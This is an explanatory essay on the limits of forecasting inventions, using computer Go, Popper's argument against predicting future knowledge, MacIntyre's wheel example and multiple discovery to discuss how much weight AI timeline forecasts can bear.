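# The limits of predicting future inventions, and what they mean for AI timelines

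## What a forecast of an invention can state

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will learn to make or do, and roughly when. Companies use such forecasts to plan research, governments use them to plan defence and regulation, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use them to estimate when machines will match human abilities. Inventions are hard to predict because the forecaster has to say something about an idea that nobody has had yet, whereas an astronomer predicting an eclipse already knows the laws of motion and the positions of the sun and moon. Several philosophers, most famously Karl Popper, have argued that nobody can know future knowledge before it is discovered. Even so, forecasters who did not know how a need would be met have often predicted that someone would meet it, and they have sometimes been right.

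Both can be true, because people mean different things by "predicting an invention". The computer that beat the world's best players of the board game Go is a useful example, because people made nearly every kind of forecast about it beforehand and nobody disputes the outcome.

### Four forecasts about a Go machine

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Programmers had been working on the game since the 1960s. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the top-rated chess player, in 1997, sceptics pointed to Go as the harder test. Deep Blue relied on brute force, searching about 200 million positions a second and scoring each with a fairly crude formula. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014), Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who wrote Go programs, gave two reasons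 why this approach worked poorly in Go. A player can have more than 250 possible moves at a turn, against roughly 40 in chess, and the value of a position is enormously difficult to define.

A **content forecast** describes what the new method is and how it works. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, predicted that within ten years engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength using the same brute force that had won at chess. The program would discard hopeless branches early and store its results for local fights to avoid recomputing them. Hsu expected a single chip to be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, with at least another hundredfold gain from running 480 such chips together and another hundredfold from ten years of progress in chipmaking, for a total of a million times Deep Blue's speed.

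A content forecast is right only if the named method does the job. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one, but it did not use the brute-force search Hsu had forecast. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo* that the program used two neural networks, which are layered webs of simple computing units that learn from examples. One network learned from 30 million moves by human experts to predict the next move, so the program needed to consider only promising moves. The other estimated who would win from a given position, so the program did not have to search to the end of the game. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Hsu's forecast was therefore wrong about what the invention would be, although he wrote only that such a machine "can be built", and AlphaGo's victory does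 not prove a brute-force champion impossible.

Without the method, Hsu's sentence becomes a **functional forecast**, that some machine will play Go at champion level. It would be right whatever method the machine used. The difficulty is specifying what counts as success. In 2009 the program Fuego beat a world-class professional without a handicap, but on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. Crazy Stone later beat a top professional on the full board, but with a head start of four stones. Even AlphaGo's success could be dated to 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, or to 2017, when it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) counts superhuman play from 2017. A functional forecast without a deadline also can't be refuted by any run of failures. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in 2014 that programs would "eventually" equal the grand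 masters, and they would not have been wrong even if every program were still losing in 2050.

An **arrival forecast** adds the missing date, or a probability for each date. Forecasts for Go varied widely. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years, maybe longer. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, said "maybe ten years" in 2014, and the game-playing researcher Michael Bowling said at most five in 2015. Hsu's ten years ran out in October 2017, so his forecast was right whether one counts the match against Lee Sedol or the one against Ke Jie in May 2017. A probability is harder to check than a fixed deadline like Hsu's, because one event cannot show that a 30% chance was the wrong number. Checking it requires many 30% forecasts, to see whether about three in ten of the events happened.

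A **trend forecast** predicts a measured quantity without naming a method. Grace, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), collected the measurements for Go. Between 2009 and 2013 a leading program, Zen19, gained close to one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year on a public Go server. In an earlier series of matches against strong young players, programs had improved by a bit under one handicap stone a year, but unevenly, with the record moving four stones in one year and not at all in another three. A forecast that extends such a line is right if later measurements fall near it. Predicting when a program will beat the best human takes two more assumptions, that the line will continue and that a particular grade is enough to win. Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, made both in 2011 and predicted the crossover in four years, which was off by one year.

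Yamashita's line did not specify how programs would improve, and their methods did change. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Then a new kind of search, which judges a move by playing out many simulated games, let programs benefit from the extra power. Late in 2014 programmers began to try deep neural networks. In *The Future as an Object of Research* (1967), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher held that extrapolation is ineffective for scientific and technological change almost on general principles, since innovation breaks sharply with past experience. Go is evidence against this claim, because the line more or less held even though the methods broke with the past. It is only one game, however, and Yamashita had some luck. Progress slowed after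 2011, so a forecaster who redrew the line in 2015 would probably have named a later year, and AlphaGo then brought a sudden jump in strength.

### Detail against security

Hsu got the date right and the method wrong. A general reason to expect this pattern is that estimates become less secure as they become more detailed. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, illustrates this with a person guessing the height of a tree. The person estimates about 25 feet, and is quite sure that the height is within 5 feet of that, virtually certain that it is within 10, and completely sure that it is between 1 inch and 100 yards, a range too wide to be useful.

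For inventions, the same trade-off follows from elementary probability. Let F be the event that some machine plays Go at champion level by October 2017, and let B be the event that a brute-force machine is the first to do so by then. B cannot happen without F, so

P(B) ≤ P(F).

The gap between the two consists of all the other ways of getting there. Write M for the event that refined random simulation, the approach Schaeffer's group favoured, gets there first by the same date, and U for the event that some method on nobody's list does. Then

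P(F) = P(B) + P(M) + P(U).

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster in 2007 had given brute force a 25% chance of succeeding by the deadline, random simulation 10% and everything else 20%. The functional forecast, that some method would succeed by then, would have stood at 55%, more than twice the figure for brute force. A forecast that names a method can never be more probable than the forecast that some method will work, provided that both concern the same job and the same deadline. If the deadlines differ, "a brute-force champion by 2100" could easily be more probable than "any champion by 2010".

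The inequality doesn't help estimate P(U). A forecaster who cannot describe any method in that category still has to estimate its probability, and leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

### Why a forecast may be out of reach

People who call inventions unpredictable do not always say what prevents prediction. The obstacle could be logical, as Popper claims, because predicting a future discovery in full would mean already possessing it, so it would no longer lie in the future. It could also be conceptual, a possibility Rescher emphasizes, because people of an earlier period may lack the ideas needed to state the later discovery. Or the forecaster may understand the proposed invention but have too little evidence about whether it will work, or when.

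These obstacles affect different kinds of forecast. The logical barrier applies only to content forecasts detailed enough to amount to the discovery, so it does not rule out predicting that a machine will win at Go. Missing concepts block content forecasts and can also block functional ones, since a forecaster must be able to describe a task before predicting that it will be done. Thin evidence affects every kind of forecast, to varying degrees. A forecaster can respond by spreading the probability over more dates and narrowing the spread as measurements come in, though more data would not help someone who lacked the concept.

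In 2007, people forecasting computer Go seem to have lacked evidence more than ideas. Neural networks dated from the 1950s. In *The Mystery of Go* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good had named a learning program as one of two routes to a competent Go player. Researchers had applied search by simulated games to Go around 2005. Anybody in the field could have understood the sentence "train networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and let them guide the search", but they had no good reason to believe that it would work. Silver and Hassabis recall that people had thought judging positions was too hard for any program. The Go case therefore shows that a predicted date can be right even when the forecaster is wrong about which known ideas will work. It is weaker evidence about inventions that need an idea nobody has.

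### AI timelines and unknown paradigms

An **AI timeline** is an arrival forecast that gives a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability or effect. People often shorten it to a single date, which leaves out most of the information. The philosopher Toby Ord gives several examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI early, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates beyond 2050. Ord's own median was 2038, with 80% of his probability spread between 3 and 100 years away. Ord was forecasting a different event from Kokotajlo's. His threshold is AI that could take over the world if it had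 bad aims, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The same problem arose with Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, but here there is far more room for disagreement about what counts.

In AI, a **paradigm** is a basic way of building and training systems. One example is deep learning, in which training adjusts a many-layered neural network until it performs a task well. Large language models, which are deep-learning systems that learn by predicting text, are a narrower paradigm within deep learning. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander draws the history as a family tree, with neural networks near the root, modern deep learning branching off around 2010 and language models in 2017. People who say that human-level AI "needs a new paradigm" may therefore have very different amounts of novelty in mind. On Alexander's account, the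 AI researcher Yann LeCun expects the first human-level systems to be deep learning but not language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else.

**Pricing in** an unknown paradigm means letting a forecast reflect the chance and the effect of inventions that nobody can yet describe. The phrase comes from financial markets, where a share price can move on the chance of an event before the event happens. An AI timeline that does this adds two probabilities. The first is that existing methods reach the stated level by a given year. The second is that they fall short but somebody finds a new paradigm, and gets it working well enough, by the same year. Forecasters can study existing methods to estimate the first. The second is P(U) from the Go example, though much more depends on it here.

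A forecaster might estimate that term explicitly from how often new paradigms have appeared in the past, or might extend a trend, as Yamashita did, assuming that new methods will keep appearing to sustain it. Alexander thinks that extending the progress of language models may give good forecasts even if language models never reach human level. This view depends on a substantial claim about a technology nobody has seen, that a successor could come soon and would probably start from wherever language models had stalled.

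It also matters to people with no strong view on language models. Ord points out that there were no language models nine years before he wrote, and he expects the core technology of AI to have changed in major ways by 2035. His median is 2038, so more than half of his probability falls on years when, by his own reckoning, the leading systems will probably differ a good deal from any that can be studied today. If nobody has yet invented the method that matters, it is unclear what the date is based on.

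Hsu could at least have explained his date, which he based on the calculated speed of a machine whose design he had sketched. AlphaGo did not follow that design, but it did use a great deal of computing power: 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its October 2015 match, by computer-go.info's count. Perhaps Hsu was lucky, in which case a date for AI is worth little until somebody can name the method. Or perhaps cheaper computing helps almost any method, including ones nobody has thought of. In that case, part of his argument held up after the rest had failed, and a forecaster can base a date on things that are measurable now.

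## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Vienna-born philosopher of science, argued that nobody can predict future knowledge. His main target was historicism, not predictions about inventions. Jordan (1963) reports in *Philosophy and Ideology* that Popper used the term for any approach to the social sciences whose main aim is to predict history. A historicist looks for laws or patterns in past events and uses them to work out what must come next. One of Popper's main examples was Karl Marx, who held that capitalism would break down into socialism, first in the most advanced capitalist country. Popper also counted Plato, Hegel, John Stuart Mill and Oswald Spengler among the historicists, according to *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021).

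Popper had most of his case ready by 1935, but he later thought it showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he announced something stronger, a refutation "for strictly logical reasons". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out its five steps, which come to this:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
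2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for predicting it.
5. So historicism has a misconceived aim, and it collapses.

Few people dispute step 1, but it includes a forecast. The conclusion applies to the future only if knowledge keeps growing and keeps influencing history. Popper thought this extremely likely, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He was therefore willing to predict that discoveries would change history, though not which ones.

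### How much Popper claimed

Popper immediately limited this result. An economist can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that they are "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". It therefore applies much more to the world's food supply in 2100 than to the number of people who will turn 65 in 2040, which depends little on new knowledge because they were all born by 1975.

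McDonough illustrates step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing faster than resources. People then learned to grow far more food, by methods that Malthus could not have described. His forecast failed because it gave too little weight to better farming of any kind, which is close to setting P(U), the probability of methods on nobody's list, to zero. Without describing the methods or knowing more chemistry than Malthus, a contemporary could have made a better forecast by writing that somebody would probably find ways to grow more food.

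Popper also had objections to historical forecasting that do not depend on the growth of knowledge. He held that scientific predictions are normally conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will follow." Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and human society is neither. His second objection was that a trend is not a law, since it may change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. This applies directly to trend forecasts, such as Yamashita's line for the strength of Go programs. Popper accepted that trends exist and can be useful to watch, but he argued that a trend itself needs explaining, so it can't guarantee a forecast. That is a good reason to distrust a long extrapolation, though it falls well short of showing that extrapolation is impossible.

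### From Monday to Friday

The argument depends mainly on step 2. Popper found this step "convincing in itself", because if knowledge really grows, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

Suppose that on Friday a laboratory will accept a new theory, T, of why a certain kind of battery fails, and that on Monday one of its chemists claims to predict this by rational methods. If she has worked out T and the evidence for it (which impurity is to blame, what crystals it forms, and at what voltage they cause a short circuit), then she has already made the discovery on Monday, even if her colleagues don't hear of it until Friday. If she lacks the evidence, T is only a hunch, and she has not predicted it by rational methods.

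The reasoning can be put in symbols. Let K(T, Monday) mean that on Monday somebody has grounds for T that are good enough for scientists to accept it. T is new on Friday only if

K(T, Friday) is true and K(T, Monday) is false.

A content forecast of T, made on Monday with equally good grounds, requires K(T, Monday) to be true. No theory can satisfy both requirements.

One other possibility is that the chemist might have grounds for thinking that the laboratory will *accept* T but no grounds for T itself, perhaps because the director likes the theory and usually wins arguments. This would still count as predicting the growth of knowledge in Popper's sense, which Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, explains as the acceptance of theories that people do not yet accept or have not yet heard of. A forecast based on the director's influence may well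 be correct, but it would be equally correct if T were false. The chemist would be predicting the laboratory's decision, which does not help her find out why batteries fail.

The proof is short because the word "new" already contains its conclusion, as Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* complains. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have but do not have now, so by definition nobody has it now. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know all the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions.

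This criticism seems right as a point about logic. But Popper's sentence starts with "if", and the history of science gives plenty of reason to think that knowledge will grow in ways nobody has anticipated, as the Mises Wire article accepts. The criticism does weaken the phrase "strictly logical", because the belief that important new things are coming has to rest on experience, even if the link between newness and unpredictability is logical.

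Whether the discovery of Neptune counts against step 2 depends on the definition. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, where an unseen planet must be. Johann Galle in Berlin then found it. One could call this a successful prediction, by scientific methods, of what astronomers were about to learn. A defender of Popper would reply that Adams and Le Verrier already had the knowledge and that Galle confirmed it. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the second preserves step 2 only by dating the discovery to the calculations instead of Galle's observation.

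### The proof of 1982

Popper admitted that his defence of step 2 was not a proof, but he said he had a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, could predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published one version in 1950 and a fuller one in *The Open Universe*, which was largely finished by 1962 but did not come out until 1982.

The argument's official target was what Popper called scientific determinism. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every particle, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Popper replaced this being with a physical machine inside the world. As *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) describes it, the machine measures its surroundings, calculates by physical means and displays a prediction. Scientific determinism is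 the claim that such a machine, inside any closed physical system, could predict the system's future state to any chosen precision. To refute it, Popper needed only one kind of event that the machine could not predict, and he proposed the machine's own future results.

**The time the calculation takes.** Suppose a computer has to work out what its own memory will hold at step *n*. It first spends *r* steps reading a description of its starting state, then simulates itself, taking at least one real step for each simulated step. By step *n*, the simulation has reached step *n* − *r* at best. If *r* is 1,000, then after a million steps the computer has worked out its state at step 999,000 at most, and it will never catch up. Popper's everyday example, which Baczyński retells, is a person drawing a plan of the room he is sitting in. The plan has to include itself and the movement of his hand,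 so he always has another stroke to add.

A computer can sometimes predict its own future quickly. For example, one that will spend the next hour printing zeros can output that prediction in a second. Popper's conclusion, as Baczyński states it, is therefore that no predictor can forecast *all* its future states. David Wolpert later proved formally, in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, that no computer can be certain of correctly answering every question about the future before that future occurs.

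**The effect on those who hear the prediction.** McDonough points out that Marx helped to defeat his own forecast, because capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and do something about them. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a machine that does the same thing on purpose. A superintelligent predictor must say which of two bulbs, blue or red, will light at noon, and it records its answer at 11:59 by pressing a blue or a red button. A sensor detects the button and lights the other bulb. Write P for the prediction and A for what happens, with 1 for blue and 0 for red. The sensor ensures that

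A = 1 − P,

whereas a correct prediction requires A = P. The only solution is P = ½, and there is no such button. The predictor can know every physical law and exactly how the sensor works, and it will still be wrong.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves that for any deterministic predictor with a fixed time limit, one can construct an experiment that the predictor gets wrong. The experiment runs the predictor on a description of that same experiment, then reverses the first digit of the predictor's answer. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks such constructions show only the obvious, that nobody can make a prediction while also acting to disprove it. He seems to be right about inventions, because laboratories do not choose their results to prove forecasters wrong.

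Forecasts do influence research in milder ways, by attracting money or scaring it off, but a forecaster who states probabilities can often allow for this. Suppose that publishing a probability *p* of success changes the true probability to 0.6 − 0.2*p*, because researchers relax when they hear that success is likely. If the forecaster publishes 50%, the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.1, which is also 50%, so the forecast is accurate. An accurate forecast exists whenever the true probability varies continuously with the published one. (The true probability cannot be below the published one when the published one is 0, or above it when the published one is 1, so the two must be equal at some value from 0 to 1.) The example of the bulbs has no accurate forecast because the sensor jumps from one extreme to the other. In practice a forecaster would rarely know the size of the reaction, but this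 is an ordinary kind of ignorance.

An outsider can avoid affecting the result by keeping the prediction secret. In one of Takács's examples, a person works out how Jacob will vote and posts him the prediction in a letter, which he opens only after voting. The prediction can be correct. Popper's answer to such cases was that once the predicted system learns about the predictor, the two form a single system, so the predictor is again predicting itself. This answer doesn't apply while the letter is unopened.

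Philosophers still disagree about how much of an advantage an outsider has in making predictions. In Takács's account, Stefaan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that an observer outside the universe could foresee both the button and the bulb. Victor Gijsbers replied that an outsider who used the same method of calculation would fail in the same way. He attributed this failure to Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rummens answered in 2024 that this was a formal construction that doesn't apply to physical agents.

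Discoveries are a simpler case. If the sealed letter contained Jacob's next theorem and a proof of it, the letter's writer would have discovered the theorem before Jacob. Nobody could write such a letter about humanity's next discovery, because the writer is part of humanity and would already have made the discovery. Popper concluded likewise that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

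### Whether the longer proof helps

Anthony O'Hear, a philosopher who has written a book on Popper, found the weak point in Popper's proof. In Baczyński's summary, O'Hear argues that the impossibility comes entirely from a regress, because each statement of what one knows is itself one more thing to know. The proof therefore concerns knowledge about one's own knowledge and does not rule out predicting future knowledge about the world.

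If O'Hear is right, and the map-drawer example suggests he is, Popper's 1982 proof does not establish the step he wanted it for. The battery laboratory cannot predict everything it will calculate and say before Friday, since its own predictions are part of what it will say. But that limit does not stop anyone there from predicting why batteries fail. They cannot do so for the earlier and simpler reason that a person with good grounds for T has already found T. The sentence Popper thought incomplete is therefore more useful for forecasting inventions than the proof he added to it.

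Most of the remaining debate over the book is about determinism. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) objects that Popper confuses determinism with prediction, since events can follow fixed laws even if nobody can calculate them. The philosopher W. B. Gallie had made a similar objection, and Popper replied that he had only ever meant to refute the version of determinism defined by prediction. Forecasters of inventions can leave this question open, because even if the laws of physics fixed a discovery long ago, it is no easier to describe in advance if nobody can do the calculation.

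The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books, accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He had reached a similar view because he thought nothing smaller than the universe could hold the information needed to predict it. He rejected the philosophy of mind that Popper attached to the argument, and he thought Popper too ready to call problems insoluble. Popper had suggested that science might never explain the origin of life. Maynard Smith replied that he hoped to live to see the problem solved, but it was still open when he died in 2004. Both men were willing to give a view on whether an explanation would come, though neither could say what it would contain.

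### Forecasts that the argument leaves alone

Step 2 covers only rational or scientific methods, so it does not exclude a lucky guess. McDonough uses this restriction to defend Spengler, who claimed to grasp the course of history by intuition, not by scientific method. But this defence gives the rest of us no reason to believe Spengler. Guesses are also a legitimate part of science in Popper's own account, in which researchers invent a bold hypothesis and then try to refute it. Somebody who writes down Friday's theory on Monday, as a conjecture to test during the week, has stated the content of a discovery before anyone could know that it was correct. Science could not work as Popper describes if this were impossible.

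A forecaster can go further and attach probabilities to several conjectures. Suppose the chemist gives 40% to an impurity, 30% to heat damage, 20% to a faulty seal and 10% to some cause she has not thought of. She has described three possible discoveries and doesn't yet know which of them, if any, the laboratory will make. Popper's argument does not touch this forecast, but probability theory imposes a closely related limit on it. If she expects to revise her views rationally as evidence comes in, her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later:

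P(T, Monday) = expected value of P(T, Friday).

If Friday's experiment will settle whether the impurity is to blame, there is a 40% chance that her probability for it will rise to 1 and a 60% chance that it will fall to 0, which averages to 0.4. She can foresee that her opinion will change a great deal, but not in which direction on balance, because if she expected to be 90% sure by Friday, she would already have reason to be 90% sure. This restates Popper's sentence about today and tomorrow in terms of degrees of belief, and it is compatible with a perfectly informative forecast on Monday. It does not help with the last 10%, which is her P(U).

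Functional forecasts escape for a different reason. The Mises Wire article mentions people who predicted television at the beginning of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. Two claims about them are easy to confuse:

- They knew that there would be some method of sending moving pictures.
- There was some method of which they knew that it would send moving pictures.

Only the second claim implies that the forecaster already has the invention, so Popper's argument rules out only that claim for anything still to be invented. A forecaster can make the first claim without having the invention, just as a mechanic who hears an engine knocking can know that some part has failed without knowing which. A functional forecast can be based on earlier progress on the task, the number of people working on it, or an existing example, as birds showed that something heavier than air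 could fly. These grounds may be weak, but that does not make the forecast contradictory.

This leaves a gap between steps 2 and 3. To predict how a discovery will affect history, a forecaster sometimes needs to know its content and sometimes only its function. Someone who foresaw cheap television in every home could have predicted a good deal about advertising and elections without knowing how a picture tube works, but could not have predicted effects that depend on the mechanism, such as which minerals the industry would need. Popper does not separate these cases in his preface. An unforeseen discovery could in principle falsify any prediction about society, but how much that possibility lowers a prediction's probability varies, and for some predictions the reduction is tiny.

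The argument also allows predictions by someone who already has knowledge that others lack. A chemist with an unpublished result can say with confidence what her field will learn next month. Whether she is predicting the growth of knowledge depends on whose knowledge Popper's "we" refers to. His argument is most plausible if "we" covers everyone, including the chemist, in which case her result stopped being future knowledge when she obtained it. If "we" means the public, step 2 is false, because insiders make such predictions all the time. An outsider who hears one learns something about what is coming, but nothing about discoveries the insider has not yet made.

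The futurist Anders Sandberg argued in a 2021 talk, *Popper vs macrohistory*, that Popper's critique overshoots its goal. He is right at least about its use against forecasts in general. A narrower version of the argument holds: nobody today can have good enough grounds to establish the full content of a discovery that nobody has yet made. This applies to every future invention, and it gives no information about how likely an invention is or when it will come. It therefore doesn't count against a forecast of when AI will arrive, careful or reckless, if the forecast doesn't specify how it will be built. A separate obstacle is that people may lack the concepts needed to describe a future invention, which the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated with the invention of the wheel.

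## MacIntyre's example of the wheel and the problem of missing concepts

Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) was a moral philosopher who doubted that managers and social scientists could predict society well enough to control it. He gave several reasons in *After Virtue* (1981), starting with a story he credited to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts to a companion that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to explain, describing a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle for the first time. He then realizes, aghast, that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

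MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that consists mainly of a radically new concept. To predict it, someone would have to say what it is, which amounts to inventing it. He wrote "radically new" because people had predicted some inventions, including flying machines. Anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas, so he counted the flying machine as new but not radically new. He also excluded prophecies, such as the prediction of aeroplanes attributed to the 16th-century English soothsayer Mother Shipton, because he was concerned only with predictions that have rational grounds.

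MacIntyre lists four sources of unpredictability, one of which is new concepts. The others are that people cannot predict choices they have not yet made, that they hide their plans from rivals trying to guess them, and that accidents change the course of events. All of these affect inventions. Louis Pasteur, for example, discovered that a weakened germ could protect chickens against cholera after he gave some birds a feeble culture by accident. But MacIntyre called the notion of prediction incoherent only in the case of new concepts.

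The wheel example differs from Popper's proof of 1982, which depends on the time a machine needs to calculate its own future. More computing power would not have helped the Stone Age forecaster, who was missing an idea. His position is also worse than that of the chemist who wanted to know on Monday why batteries fail. She could name three possible causes, and she kept 10% for one she had not thought of. Suppose the real cause is a kind of reaction that no chemist has yet conceived. When a colleague explains this new idea, N, on Friday, her leftover category splits in two:

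P(U) = P(N) + P(U′),

where U′ covers whatever she still has not thought of. Nothing she believed on Monday determines how much of the 10% should go to N. She may still have been right to reserve 10%, and she could have chosen that figure by checking how often past investigations ended in a surprise. A missing concept prevents her from dividing P(U) into named parts, but it does not prevent her from estimating the total.

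### Describing a wheel and inventing one

A forecaster can sometimes predict what an invention will do without specifying what it is. The Stone Age forecaster could have said that within ten years somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that then took four. This is a functional forecast, and a wheel, a greased sledge or a tame ox could make it true. MacIntyre came close to this point later in the same chapter. He imagined a chess player who knows that he and his identical twin always make the same move in the same endgame position. If he hears that his brother faced his current position yesterday, he can predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but not whether he will move his knight or his bishop. Whether he can predict the move depends on how he describes it. MacIntyre did not apply this point to inventions, but it applies to them just as well.

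People can also describe an invention without being able to make it. Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, gives an example in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it learned that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and he almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the time. Somebody who read his patent in 1930 could have made a broadly right content forecast of an amplifier without vacuum tubes, but would have been no closer to building one. This possibility is easy to miss in the wheel example because a wheel sounds easy to make once a person has the idea.

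The wheel may not have been radically new. The forecaster explains it, "doubtless with difficulty", to a listener who presumably knows about round things, rolling logs and dragging loads. If the forecaster can build the concept from those, the wheel is as much a combination of familiar ideas as the flying machine. Otherwise, the explanation would have failed before he invented anything. MacIntyre needs a concept that nobody could build from what people already understand, and the wheel does not seem to be one.

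Nicholas Rescher (2012) gives better examples. The ancients owned swords but did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had neither concept. They could not have understood the half-life of californium, the time it takes half of a sample of that radioactive metal to decay, even if someone had told them what it was. A teacher would first have had to explain elements, then atoms, then nuclei, then decay. Each of these ideas depends on earlier ones, so the problem gets worse the further ahead a forecaster looks.

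Rescher also thinks that scientists a generation ago could not even have asked most of the questions scientists now ask. This limits forecasting more than MacIntyre's argument does, because it extends to functional forecasts. An ancient Greek could have hoped for a cure for the plague but not for a way to read a genome. "Most" is probably an exaggeration for a single generation, since physicists in the 1980s were already asking what dark matter is. Practical needs also change more slowly than scientific questions do. People have wanted to move loads, treat disease and send messages for thousands of years, which gives a forecaster of inventions an advantage over a forecaster of physics.

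When people can state the problem, Rescher sees nothing inherently wrong with predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery. He denies only that anyone can say in advance what it will be. He is more doubtful about estimating how much remains to be discovered. Geologists can estimate the amount of undiscovered oil because they know the size of the earth, he argues, but nobody knows how much knowledge there is to find. That is true, but forecasters rarely need the total. They usually need to know only how often scientists have made discoveries of a certain kind, and MacIntyre himself accepted that researchers had explained the frequency of some types of discovery in particular periods.

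### When several people invent the same thing

How far ahead people have the concepts to predict inventions is partly an empirical question. Some evidence comes from **multiple discovery**, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with his own telephone. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?", most of them pairs from within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 examples by 1961, by Potter's account. Merton suggested that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle and that the ones made only once need a special explanation, as *Classics in Historiography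 of Science* reports.

MacIntyre held that nobody could rationally have predicted one of his own examples, the theorem of the 1930s with which Alan Turing laid a foundation for computer science. Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide which formulas of logic are provable. But they were answering a question that David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had published in 1928. A mathematician in 1930 could not have supplied the proof without proving the theorem, but could reasonably have forecast that somebody would soon settle the question.

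MacIntyre thought Church's result itself ruled out forecasts of mathematics. He argued that a program that picked out some of the formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years would need a decision procedure of the kind Church had shown to be impossible. Church's theorem does not support this conclusion, because it rules out only a procedure that is right about every formula. Procedures exist for limited groups of formulas, such as the method taught in school for checking sums, and a program that gave each conjecture a probability would not need a decision procedure.

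When two people independently invent the same thing, the invention did not depend on something only one of them had. If Gray could describe a telephone without Bell's help, a well-informed engineer could probably have done so somewhat earlier. Bell and Gray both invented the telephone and neither predicted it, as MacIntyre could point out. But an observer in 1875 could have noticed that several people were trying to send sound by wire and judged that there was a good chance one of them would succeed.

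The gap between duplicates also gives a minimum for how long an idea was within reach. For Lilienfeld and Bell Labs it was 22 years. The true period may be much longer than the gap, because independent rediscovery usually stops once an invention becomes public. Anyone capable of repeating the work is likely to have heard of it, as Matt Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?*

### How common duplicates are

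A list of duplicate discoveries cannot show how often duplication happens, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Clancy, an economist, therefore collected studies that start with a whole body of work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, that implies a rate of about 2.5% per project. Of the protein structures that biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% had more than one team working on them independently. The rate was far lower for American patents, where official decisions about who had invented something first equaled about 0.02% of the patents from a similar period.

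Potter got a very different answer by starting from Wikipedia's list of historically important inventions. He examined about 190 made between 1800 and 1970 and found that 105 of them, or 55%, had an independent duplicate. A duplicate could be a description of a plausible mechanism, a serious attempt to build the invention, or a success. In 72 cases, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. For example, seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

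The number of people looking for a solution could explain much of the difference. Suppose that *n* groups work on a problem independently and each has a probability *p* of solving it within ten years. Then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

P(at least two succeed) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

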